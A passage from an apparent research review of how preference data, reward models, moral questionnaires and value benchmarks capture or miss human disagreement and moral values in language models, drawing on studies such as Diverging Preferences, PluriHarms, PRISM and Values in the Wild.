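Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets favour useful information over justice, well-being and other social values. But the percentages for Anthropic's preferred and rejected answers are almost identical, and they should differ if the labels captured what workers valued. The labels seem mostly to capture what a conversation is about. For instance, the classifier labelled a question about buying a slave "justice and rights" and a question about the size of the armed forces "wisdom and knowledge". It also processed at most 128 tokens (words or word fragments) of each text. Since the preferred and rejected versions of a conversation usually differ only in the last answer, the classifier may often have processed the same words for both.

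The audit shows that few of these conversations concern justice or rights, so a model has few chances to learn how people want it to handle these topics. To find out what people value, researchers need to look at how the two answers differ and why annotators disagree about them.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement between annotators in two datasets whose original releases contained only combined labels. MultiPref has four annotators for each of its 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of its 12,000. After setting aside cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, the team found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten types, though a disagreement can have more than one cause.

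| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| A refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
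| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

These figures help show how much of the disagreement is moral, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreement rates do not. Very little of it was moral in HelpSteer2. Refusals mattered much more in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. A low agreement rate is therefore poor evidence of a clash of values unless researchers also know what the requests were. The categories involve some judgment, since the researchers who applied them agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

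### Reward models and contested answers

Reward models can preserve a 70/30 split in preferences when many people have compared the same two answers, but they usually have to predict the split for answers that nobody has compared. Zhang and colleagues found that they predict it poorly, even after training on every individual label. The models scored the preferred answer higher by about as much on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed. When the team used this gap to identify contested pairs in MultiPref, the AUC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

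They had more success with a reward model that predicts an average score μ for each answer and also how much people's scores vary. If ties are left out, the probability that someone prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / *s*)

where *s* is the spread of the difference between the two scores and Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve. Suppose A's average is 1 point higher. If *s* is 0.5, about 98% of people prefer A, but if *s* is 3, only 63% do. An ordinary reward model would record just the 1-point gap.

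This method raised the AUC for finding contested pairs in MultiPref to 0.62, which is still far from reliable. Tracking disagreement didn't make the model worse at predicting which answer people preferred. Its accuracy was 66%, the same as an ordinary model's.

Using a language model as the judge instead of people can also hide disagreement. A language model asked to compare MultiPref answers picked a winner in 73% of the cases where people agreed and in 74% of those where they didn't. A developer who trained on these verdicts couldn't tell from them which cases people had disagreed on.

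### Answers without a stable preference

All this work assumes that annotators have preferences to disagree about, but in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no such preferences. They draw on about sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making to describe three problems that researchers can't distinguish using an agreement rate.

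- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In one preference dataset, an annotator rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.
- A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. An annotator gave 87 and later 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer might seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.
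- Measurement non-invariance occurs when people understand the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, their ratings will differ even if they want the same things from a chatbot. Each may be perfectly consistent, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem.

The first two examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also tested *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate how harmful 150 requests were, from 0 to 100. In the pairs of similar items that Ghafouri's team examined, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs from PRISM and 36% from PluriHarms. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for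 much the same thing.

The researchers also classified 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. These counts cover only the unstable cases, and the classification depends on what the researchers thought a person could reasonably have an opinion about. For example, a greeting might deserve 100 on its own and 10 next to a livelier one.

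In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Someone who scores nearly everything above 85 can't give two scores 15 points apart, so an annotator can look consistent just by being strict. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore remove mostly lenient ones. Someone who scores everything near zero would also look consistent, though, so strictness may not explain the whole difference. Estimating strictness separately, as Kennedy and colleagues did for hate speech annotators, would help. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

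One possible defense of current practice is that unstable choices still contain information. If someone prefers A on three days out of four, a reward model can learn that as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for many constructed preferences, but not for non-attitudes or for choices that depend on wording or order.

Whether the reply works depends on how annotators without a settled view choose. Suppose half the annotators have a settled view, and 90% of them prefer A. If the other half choose at random, A gets 45% + 25% = 70% of the votes. The reward model learns the right order, but with a gap of 0.85 instead of 2.20. If the other half all pick B because it is longer, A gets only 45% and the model learns the wrong order. More data would fix neither error, but the first is much less serious.

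PluriHarms also contains evidence that people's ratings aren't just noise. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. If a person's ratings were random, the earlier ones wouldn't help predict the rest. Some of the improvement may come from learning how strict the person is, and with an error of nearly 20 points, many of the person's answers could still be unstable.

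### Datasets that record who is judging

Pluralistic alignment, a broader response to disagreement, aims to represent people's differing values in a model instead of averaging them. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions proposed by Taylor Sorensen, who led the work on Kaleido, and others. A model can offer several reasonable answers, adopt a perspective the user chooses, or give answers in the proportions found in a population. According to *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a study of how to steer models towards particular values, standard training with one reward model tends to make outputs more uniform.

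All three versions require data on who prefers what. Five projects have collected it, and each brings back a practice from earlier annotation research.

| Project | Who judged | Practice it brings back | Authors' links to earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (2023) | Raters from varied demographic groups | Treating disagreement about safety as information | Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran studied majority voting on hate speech and emotion labels with Aida Mostafazadeh Davani |
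| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 people in 75 countries | Linking each rating to the person who gave it | Hannah Rose Kirk, Paul Röttger and Bertie Vidgen had worked on hate speech |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 15,000 people in five countries | Choosing texts varied enough for differences to show | No known link |
| PluriHarms (2026) | 100 people in the United States | Measuring annotators' values with questionnaires | Maarten Sap studied hate speech annotators, and Sydney Levine worked on Delphi |
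| Ali and colleagues (2025) | 1,095 people in the United States and Germany | Graded ratings, and keeping every rating | No known link |

DICES, PRISM and PluriHarms are good evidence of influence, because their researchers studied disagreement among annotators both before and after moving to chatbots. However, most of them came from hate speech research rather than the study of moral language.

No developer has been confirmed to have trained a released model on any of these five datasets. Community Alignment is the most likely candidate because researchers at Meta built it, but that doesn't show Meta used it in a product. The documented uses are in research. For example, *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) uses PluriHarms to test how well models predict individual people's ratings. By contrast,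 Nvidia trained a large reward model on HelpSteer2, using combined labels. The public version of that dataset also left out the examples with the most disagreement.

### Moral questionnaires in PluriHarms

PluriHarms has the clearest connection to moral psychology. Its annotators completed a 20-item version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a short values survey, and an empathy test. Li and colleagues had a language model write 62,612 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They used Kaleido, the model built from Delphi queries, to identify the values at stake in each one. A search program then selected 150 requests that involved varied values and included many borderline cases.

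The questionnaires explained less of the variation in ratings than Sap's earlier work might suggest. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, accounted for 27% of it. Annotators' backgrounds and psychological traits accounted for 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to combine. The researchers point out that most of the variation was bound to come from the requests, which ranged from benign to dangerous. They also merged the questionnaire answers into three broad factors that they call weakly interpretable, so the result is limited evidence about care or purity in particular. In the 2021 hate speech study, a questionnaire about racism predicted ratings of racist posts much better, perhaps because both were about racism.

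### Keeping every rating

Ali and colleagues had participants rate answers to gender-related requests on five qualities, including toxicity, using a 5-point scale. Ratings of the same answer differed in about 85% of cases. The team then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven models on each version, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' outputs.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
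|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's choice | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. Keeping them all also gave the models about three times as much data, but that can't explain the whole gain, because averaging produces only one rating per answer and worked almost as well. Majority vote may do worse mainly because it discards how strongly people reacted, and less because it discards who dissented. Requiring full agreement also did poorly, which is less surprising because that rule throws away most of the answers.

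These results match Wulczyn and colleagues' findings on Wikipedia comments. The team behind these results counted a less toxic model as a better one and used a single model to measure toxicity, so the experiment shows only that disagreement is useful for reaching one agreed goal. It doesn't test whether the models served people with different values more fairly.

Demographic groups are also a rough proxy for values. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's (a difference of 0.035). But agreement on toxicity was low within every group the team compared (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44), so a model trained on women's preferences would still average over much disagreement among women.

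### Cost and consistent policies

Cost may explain why some developers don't collect several ratings per item. PluriHarms used 15,000 ratings on 150 requests, and the same number of ratings could cover 15,000 comparisons at one rating each. OpenAI gave cost as its reason for using one labeller for most comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a cheaper check, repeating a small share of the items to see whether people answer consistently, though nobody has yet established how small that share could be.

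Other developers know that users disagree but still want one policy. Zhang and colleagues' examples are refusing whenever some users think the model should, and asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. The same reasoning leads a social media company to enforce one rule on hate speech. It applies much better to refusals than to length or format, which a chatbot can adapt to each user without affecting anyone else.

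A developer with such a policy can still lose points for it. Zhang and colleagues used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades chatbots. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the grader always preferred the chatbot that complied. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would stop the unfair grading, but the benchmark would no longer test the cases that people dispute, as happened when Hendrycks and colleagues dropped items from ETHICS.

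## Moral questionnaires, value benchmarks and observed conversations

Preference data record which answers people liked, but they don't show what values a finished model expresses. ETHICS, an early benchmark, tested only whether models could predict people's moral judgments. Later researchers questioned models more directly, at first with questionnaires psychologists had written for people. Others looked for values in models' answers to realistic requests.

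### Early questionnaire studies

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how relevant various concerns are to their moral judgments, and how far they agree with statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being." Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave its 30 questions to Google's PaLM and several versions of GPT-3. They asked each question 50 times and kept the most common answer. They then compared each model with groups of American, Korean and anonymous online respondents:

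distance = Σ |model's score − group's average score|

The sum has one term for each of the five foundations. Most of the models were closest to a conservative group, but this may not reflect a political leaning. Conservatives score the five foundations fairly evenly, and so would a weak model that gave much the same answer to every question. The team believed that OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3 with human feedback. That version was closest to moderate Koreans, but it was further from people in general than the version before it.

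The scores stayed fairly stable when the team put unrelated dialogue from books before the questions, but prompts about morality could change them. The team also asked GPT-3 to donate to Save the Children. When told to prioritise preventing harm, it gave 39% less than when told to prioritise loyalty. A person who cared most about suffering would presumably give more, so the prompt changed the model's behaviour, but not in the way the moral foundation's name suggests.

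*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) applied older tools from moral psychology to text written by language models. Simmons took 3,000 scenarios from Moral Stories and ETHICS and asked four models to explain, as a liberal or as a conservative, why each was moral or immoral. He then scored the explanations with three moral foundations dictionaries. In 49 of 60 comparisons, the "liberal" text used more words for care and fairness, or the "conservative" text used more words for loyalty, authority and purity, as moral foundations theory predicts. The effects in the other 11 comparisons were all tiny.

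Simmons reused both the dictionaries and the ethics corpora, but to measure models rather than train them. His results also make the questionnaire studies harder to interpret, because if a model can produce either side's moral language on request, it is unclear whose values its questionnaire score reflects.

### 116 scenes and an American baseline

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared 21 models from six developers with a nationally representative sample of Americans. The models rated 116 short scenes from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). For each foundation, Kirgis calculated

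difference = average of (model's rating − average human rating)

If Americans rate a scene 2.2 on average and a model rates it 1.5, the difference is −0.7, which means the model's rating is milder.

| Foundation | Example | Models compared with Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Care | A teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway | Harsher |
| Fairness | A student copies a classmate's exam answers | Harsher |
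| Liberty | A man tells his fiancée to join his political party | Harsher |
| Loyalty | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year | Milder, with the largest gap |
| Authority | A girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders | Milder |
| Purity | A man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it | Milder |

Kirgis shows the sizes of these gaps only in plots. OpenAI's models judged disloyalty especially mildly. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average, giving less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to that average.

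A typical American liberal would differ from the average American in the same direction as most of these models do, so a large gap doesn't mean that a model's judgments are unlike anyone's. The human ratings also date from a 2015 study, and public opinion may have shifted since.

The models Abdulhai and colleagues studied looked conservative in 2023, and the ones Kirgis studied looked liberal two years later. Preference training could explain the change, but so could larger models or the switch from abstract questions to concrete scenes. Kirgis acknowledges that his study can't identify which stage of training produced the differences. He suggests that disloyalty often involves being honest, which developers reward. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which assistant training made models worse at imitating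 people, and the effect grew with each generation. That would fit the drift Kirgis found, though a chatbot can behave well without resembling the average American.

Kirgis also checked whether the foundations relate to one another in models as they do in people. Models that were harsh about disloyalty also tended to be harsh about disobedience and impurity, as the theory predicts. However, harshness about harm was more closely correlated with harshness about impurity and disobedience than with harshness about unfairness. Kirgis attributes this to developers' efforts to prevent toxic output. Some models may also be stricter overall than others, like the hate speech annotators whose strictness Kennedy and colleagues estimated.

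### Thirty reworded scenarios

A model's answers can match people's for the wrong reason. In one study, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, and some researchers saw this as a reason to replace human participants with models. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models had seen these scenarios, or very similar ones, during training.

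The researchers changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words in each. For example, a campaign to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners became a campaign to release *rightfully* convicted ones. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They also tested four models, including Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million answers from psychology experiments.

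| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between own original and reworded ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

GPT-4o-mini rated the two prisoner campaigns almost the same, at 3.86 and 3.81, whereas people's average rating fell from 2.60 for the first to −1.35 for the second. The model also gave −3.9 to a person who ran on the course to win a marathon, presumably because the runner in the original version had taken a shortcut. Llama's and Centaur's ratings reflected more of the changes in meaning. Centaur did no better than the Llama model it was built on, so training on human answers hadn't made its ratings reflect the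 new meanings any better.

The near-perfect correlations for the original scenarios show that the models could tell good actions from bad, but they are weak evidence that the models made finer distinctions. People thought 16 of the scenarios were clearly good and 14 clearly bad, so a rater that gave 4 to every good action and −4 to every bad one would also have a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages.

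Some of the reworded items are poor tests too. People's ratings of a man who stops his wife from leaving Earth or interacting with aliens averaged −0.06 and varied widely. When people have no settled view of a bizarre case, a model that disagrees with their average hasn't clearly made a mistake. But this doesn't explain the models' errors on the prisoner and marathon examples. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's much stronger models may well catch these changes. The experiment is still a good reason to test any model on new items before substituting its answers for people's.

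### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) evaluated three human questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations, using 17 models. They first checked reliability, meaning whether a model gives the same answers when an irrelevant detail changes.

Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers rephrased the questions. They were much less consistent when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, so that a scale started with "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree". Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire after this change. The order should hardly affect a respondent who reads the options, so many of these answers reflected the form of the question as well as its content.

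The researchers then compared each model's scores with its behaviour in ordinary tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advised people on moral dilemmas. If the questionnaires worked, a model that scored high for authority would more often advise people not to stand up to a boss. None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. For sexism and racism, the models with better scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low for sexism but wrote letters that praised women for their warmth, a stereotype that can hurt their chances of being hired.

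One likely reason is that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" is obviously about sexism, so it triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. People also hide their prejudices when they answer questionnaires, but Jung and colleagues cite research in which people's scores still relate to their behaviour.

The study tested only 17 models, several from the same family, which is a small sample for conclusions about correlation. At that size, a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The same problem affects the study's more encouraging result, that sexism and racism scores correlated (0.47), as they do in people. Each questionnaire was paired with only one task, so a different task might have given a different result.

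A test's format can limit what it measures, even when a model answers consistently. *MoralBench* (2024), a two-part benchmark based on moral foundations, found that models that scored high on one part sometimes did poorly on the other. Its developers suspect that the models had learned to recognise moral keywords. Kirgis cites a similar finding by Nunes and colleagues that models' answers to abstract moral questions were inconsistent with their judgments of concrete scenes.

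Psychologists validate a questionnaire by giving it to many people and checking that their answers vary as the theory predicts, but it is unclear what the equivalent sample would be for a language model. Jung and colleagues treat each model as one person. A researcher could also treat a single model as a population by asking it to play many people, but the results would then depend on which people the researcher had invented. A human respondent brings the same history to every question, whereas Simmons's models changed their moral vocabulary when he changed one word in the prompt.

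### Moral foundations inside models

The failure of a questionnaire to predict behaviour doesn't mean that a model has no organised moral concepts. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for them inside 14 models. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists for about 200 scenes per foundation and calculated a direction for each one:

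care direction = average list for care scenes − average list for other scenes

They scaled each direction to a length of 1. Multiplying each number in a direction by the matching number in a new text's list, then adding the results, gives the text's score. If the lists had only two numbers, for example, a care direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a comment's list of (2, 1) would give a care score of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

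The team checked the directions against human-labelled comments from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. In all seven models tested before instruction training, comments with a given label scored higher on the matching direction. The models had therefore learned something about all five foundations from ordinary web text alone. Later training strengthened some directions and weakened others, depending on the developer.

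The separation was often modest. The team guarantees only an AUC above 0.55, barely better than guessing, in the layer of each model that separated the texts best.

The strongest evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a direction to the model's internal numbers while it works:

new list = old list + α × care direction

With α = 0.5, the list (2, 1) becomes (2.3, 1.4), and its care score rises from 2 to 2.5. Steering the models this way shifted their answers to a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in proportion in 68 of 70 cases. It also changed their answers about political ideology as research on humans would predict. The directions therefore affect the models' answers and are not just a by-product of the text.

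However, the researchers measured these effects with questionnaires, and questionnaires failed to predict behaviour in Jung and colleagues' study. Steering a model towards authority makes it agree more with statements about authority, but that doesn't show whether it would also advise someone to obey a bad manager.

Yu and colleagues go too far when they also see their results as support for the view that morality has several foundations rather than one. They sorted the scenes into five categories before they looked for directions, and scenes about bosses and parents differ from scenes about corpses in subject as well as in moral concern. A program could therefore separate the scenes by subject even if every moral judgment were ultimately based on harm.

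This study has unusually direct links to the older research. Morteza Dehghani, who worked on the labelled tweets and Reddit comments, co-wrote it, and it reuses the Reddit labels, a moral foundations dictionary and a questionnaire from the same line of research. Researchers used these tools to study how models work, but the study doesn't show that any developer used them to train a model.

### Values in conversations with Claude

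Researchers can study models' values by looking at what models write for users instead of asking models about their values. This method returns to coding moral content in text, which began with counting words in sermons, but now uses a language model to code the text.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. They started with 700,000 conversations and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer called for interpretation rather than just facts. For privacy reasons, they had Claude identify the values in each conversation. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that appeared to influence an answer. For instance, if a user complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

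Huang and colleagues identified 3,307 values in the conversations they studied. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Few of these would appear in a moral questionnaire. They argue that frameworks made for people suit AI systems poorly, and that a model's hedonism score probably reveals little about its behaviour.

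Many of the other values depended on the topic. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in about 5%. It stated its own values most openly when it resisted or reframed a user's. Rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" helped the team find conversations in which users may have got around Claude's safeguards.

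Drawing categories from the conversations avoids forcing them into five chosen in advance, but the results still depend on the coding instructions. Under a prompt that counted only values users stated outright, 54.9% of conversations had none. Under a second prompt, about how Claude responded to the user's values, only 35.7% had none to respond to. Human reviewers judged that 98.8% of the labels for Claude's values fitted the conversation. This is good evidence that the labels were reasonable, but not that they identify what caused an answer. The label "historical accuracy", for example, may partly describe the topic. The value labels in *Value Imprint* had the same problem.

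The researchers acknowledge that Claude may also be biased toward finding helpfulness in its own answers. The method needs many real conversations, so a developer can't use it before release.

### Moral advice when people disagree

Users choose what to talk to Claude about, so their conversations don't show how a person would have answered the same request. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, made that comparison with 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole?* They had a model rewrite each post to remove signs of the forum, because models may have seen the originals in training. They then asked ten models for a verdict and a reason as many times as there were human verdicts, about 32 per dilemma on average, and calculated

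gap = |share of people who find the action acceptable − share of model answers that do|

If 55% of people approve and a model approves 95% of the time, the gap is 0.40. The best models had an average gap of 0.25. They did well when people agreed with each other, but when people were almost evenly split on a dilemma, the gap for OpenAI's models rose to about 0.34. A model that always gave the same verdict would have a gap of about 0.5 on these evenly split dilemmas.

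The researchers also used Kaleido, the model built from Delphi queries, to identify the values in each explanation, which they grouped into 60 categories. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations but only 35.2% in people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% for models and 5.5% for people. Models and people shared nine of their top ten values, so the models mostly appealed to popular values and left out less common ones, such as child welfare.

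One person asked about the same dilemma 32 times would also give less varied answers than 32 strangers, so it would be unfair to criticise a single adviser for this. The gap matters more for language models because a few of them advise a very large number of people, who might otherwise have heard different opinions. Combining answers from several models only reduced the average gap to 0.22, so the models seem to share many of the same habits.

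Giving models a sample of the values people bring up on similar topics improved the match by 64.3%. A developer using this method would first need to collect people's explanations, and would still have to decide whose to use. The team, which included Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, who also worked on XSTest, kept the full range of verdicts for each dilemma instead of taking a majority vote.

Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) also let models answer freely in *D2VBench*, but their 10,000 dilemmas are invented. Language models wrote them in Chinese, and people checked and revised them. In one, a pesticide dealer must decide what to do when the government bans his products, his father opposes any change and rival dealers threaten a boycott. After a model answers, two other models match its answer to one or more of four prepared options. For every option, they also check how many of about 13 points the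 answer covers, such as risks, responsibilities and practical obstacles.

The option closest to what the researchers call universal values gets a weight of 1.5, and the others get 1. If an answer covers 9 of 13 points for the favoured option and 6 of 13 for another, the score is

100 × (1.5 × 9/13 + 6/13) / (1.5 + 1) = 60

GPT-5.1 did best of eight models with an average of 65.7, and Doubao 1.6 was last with 55.3. All eight were better at justifying an action than at explaining how to carry it out.

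The score measures thoroughness more than values. If an answer matches only one option, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. A full defence of giving in to the boycott could therefore score as well as a full defence of protecting the river. This helps explain why changing the weight from 1.1 to 1.9 moved every model's score by less than one point.

The fixed options are also a problem, because free answers don't avoid forced choice if a grader must later fit them into one of four options. Of 100 answers the researchers read that matched none of the four, 62 suggested turning to the police, the courts or another institution. Hao and colleagues regard this as avoiding responsibility, but for some of these dilemmas it may be the best advice.

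### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models share people's reluctance to make some very difficult moral choices. They described two patients who needed the same kidney, using details such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and asked nine models to choose between them. They compared the models' answers with human answers from earlier studies.

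In 14 of these choices, people picked the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. Each model answered the full set 60 times. The models in the main comparison made the less common choice between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. Models mostly agreed with people that younger patients and lighter drinkers should come first, but they differed over dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, unlike most people.

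The difference in variation has the same weakness as in the Reddit study, because it compares many people with one model. A second test avoids this problem by letting respondents choose to flip a coin, which measures indecision within a single answer. People often chose this option, but the models almost never did, as Hadi Hosseini explains in Fetzer (2026), *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State University article. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made models more willing to express indecision, though not in the same cases as people.

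Preference training may contribute to this by favouring the majority's answer, but the study didn't test that explanation. It also isn't obvious that a model should copy human indecision. A hospital needs a consistent policy for allocating organs, and patients could reasonably object if the outcome depended on an adviser's mood. But a doctor who consults a model would benefit from knowing that people disagree about a case, which a confident answer wouldn't show.

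### Testing moral competence

These studies mostly judge models by the answers they give. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues object in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) that such tests measure final verdicts and neglect the reasoning behind them. In a 2026 roadmap, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for morally relevant reasons).

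Haas and colleagues' roadmap identifies three obstacles to measuring moral competence. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it (*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, 2026). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the other two: moral judgment involves many interacting considerations, some of them irrelevant to the case, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives.

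Schröder and colleagues' rewordings are a simple way to test for imitation. A competent judge should change the verdict when "wrongfully" becomes "rightfully" and keep it when only the prisoner's name changes. HateCheck and XSTest apply the same principle to hate speech and refusals. A model can pass such a test without being competent, but if it fails, its correct verdict on the original didn't come from understanding the case.

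In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) score models on five abilities: noticing what is morally relevant, judging how much each feature matters, explaining why, reaching a coherent verdict and recognising when they need more information. The kidney scenarios would test only some of these. They list the relevant features, so a model doesn't need to find them, and they don't reward it for asking how long each patient would live with the transplant.

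Someone still has to decide what counts as good reasoning. Kilov and colleagues compare models with ethicists, whose judgments are also open to dispute. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes testing structural conditions rather than using a human standard. This avoids choosing whose morality to copy, but a model's values could be well organised and still be bad.

### Where the results conflict

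Yu and colleagues found organised moral concepts inside models, while Jung and colleagues found that moral questionnaire scores predicted little about advice. Both findings can be right, because the concepts that control a model's answers to abstract questions about authority may have little influence on its advice about a particular boss. Researchers could test this by steering a model along the authority direction and then coding the advice it writes. If the advice changed, the questionnaire would be a poor measure of concepts that do guide behaviour. If the advice didn't change, the concepts would matter less than the steering results suggest.

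The studies of realistic answers also report different results on how varied models' values are. Huang and colleagues found thousands of values in Claude's conversations, whereas Russo and colleagues found that models relied on a handful. Much of the difference comes from how the teams grouped values, since Huang's team kept 3,307 labels and Russo's merged similar ones into 60. The requests also differed, as Claude's users wanted help with everything from marketing to fiction, while the Reddit dilemmas all asked who was in the wrong. A model can express many values across such varied tasks and still draw on only a few when it gives moral advice.

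Kirgis's finding about loyalty is harder to reconcile with either study. With a rating scale, researchers can have every model judge disloyalty and compare models with people on identical scenes, but users may rarely ask about such scenes. Observed conversations show which values come up in practice, but Claude might seldom mention loyalty only because few users raise it. To learn whether the models' mild judgments of disloyalty affect anyone, researchers would need to find real requests that involve loyalty and have people answer the same ones.

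## What surveys, reference lists and co-author networks show about the disciplines

Some datasets, procedures and people connect moral psychology or hate speech research to alignment, but these examples don't show how common such links were. Literature surveys, reference lists and co-authorship records give a broader picture.

### One theory and its word list

In January 2023, Vida and colleagues searched three databases for papers on morality in language processing and took the first 100 results from each. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they had 84, and they found eight more in those papers' bibliographies.

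Of the 92 papers, 59 mentioned moral psychology and 26 mentioned an ethical theory from moral philosophy. Ten papers mentioned both, and 17 mentioned neither. Of the 59, 49 used moral foundations theory. Six papers used Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and only one used Kohlberg's work. The search terms probably don't explain why more papers mentioned psychology than philosophy, since they included "deontology" and "utilitarianism" but no psychological theory.

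A more likely cause is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which 35 of the papers used. A team could download the word list and start measuring moral language in a million tweets the same day. A team using a different theory might first have had to build its own list or label its own texts. Once several papers had used the dictionary, later teams also needed it to compare their results with earlier ones, and three teams published extended versions. The survey can't prove this explanation, because a theory that was already popular would also attract more tools.

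The word list could even replace a definition. Vida and colleagues found that 61 of the papers, about two thirds, didn't define their moral terms. They quote a 2019 paper whose authors set out to "capture morality in tweets" by counting words that matched an expanded version of the dictionary.

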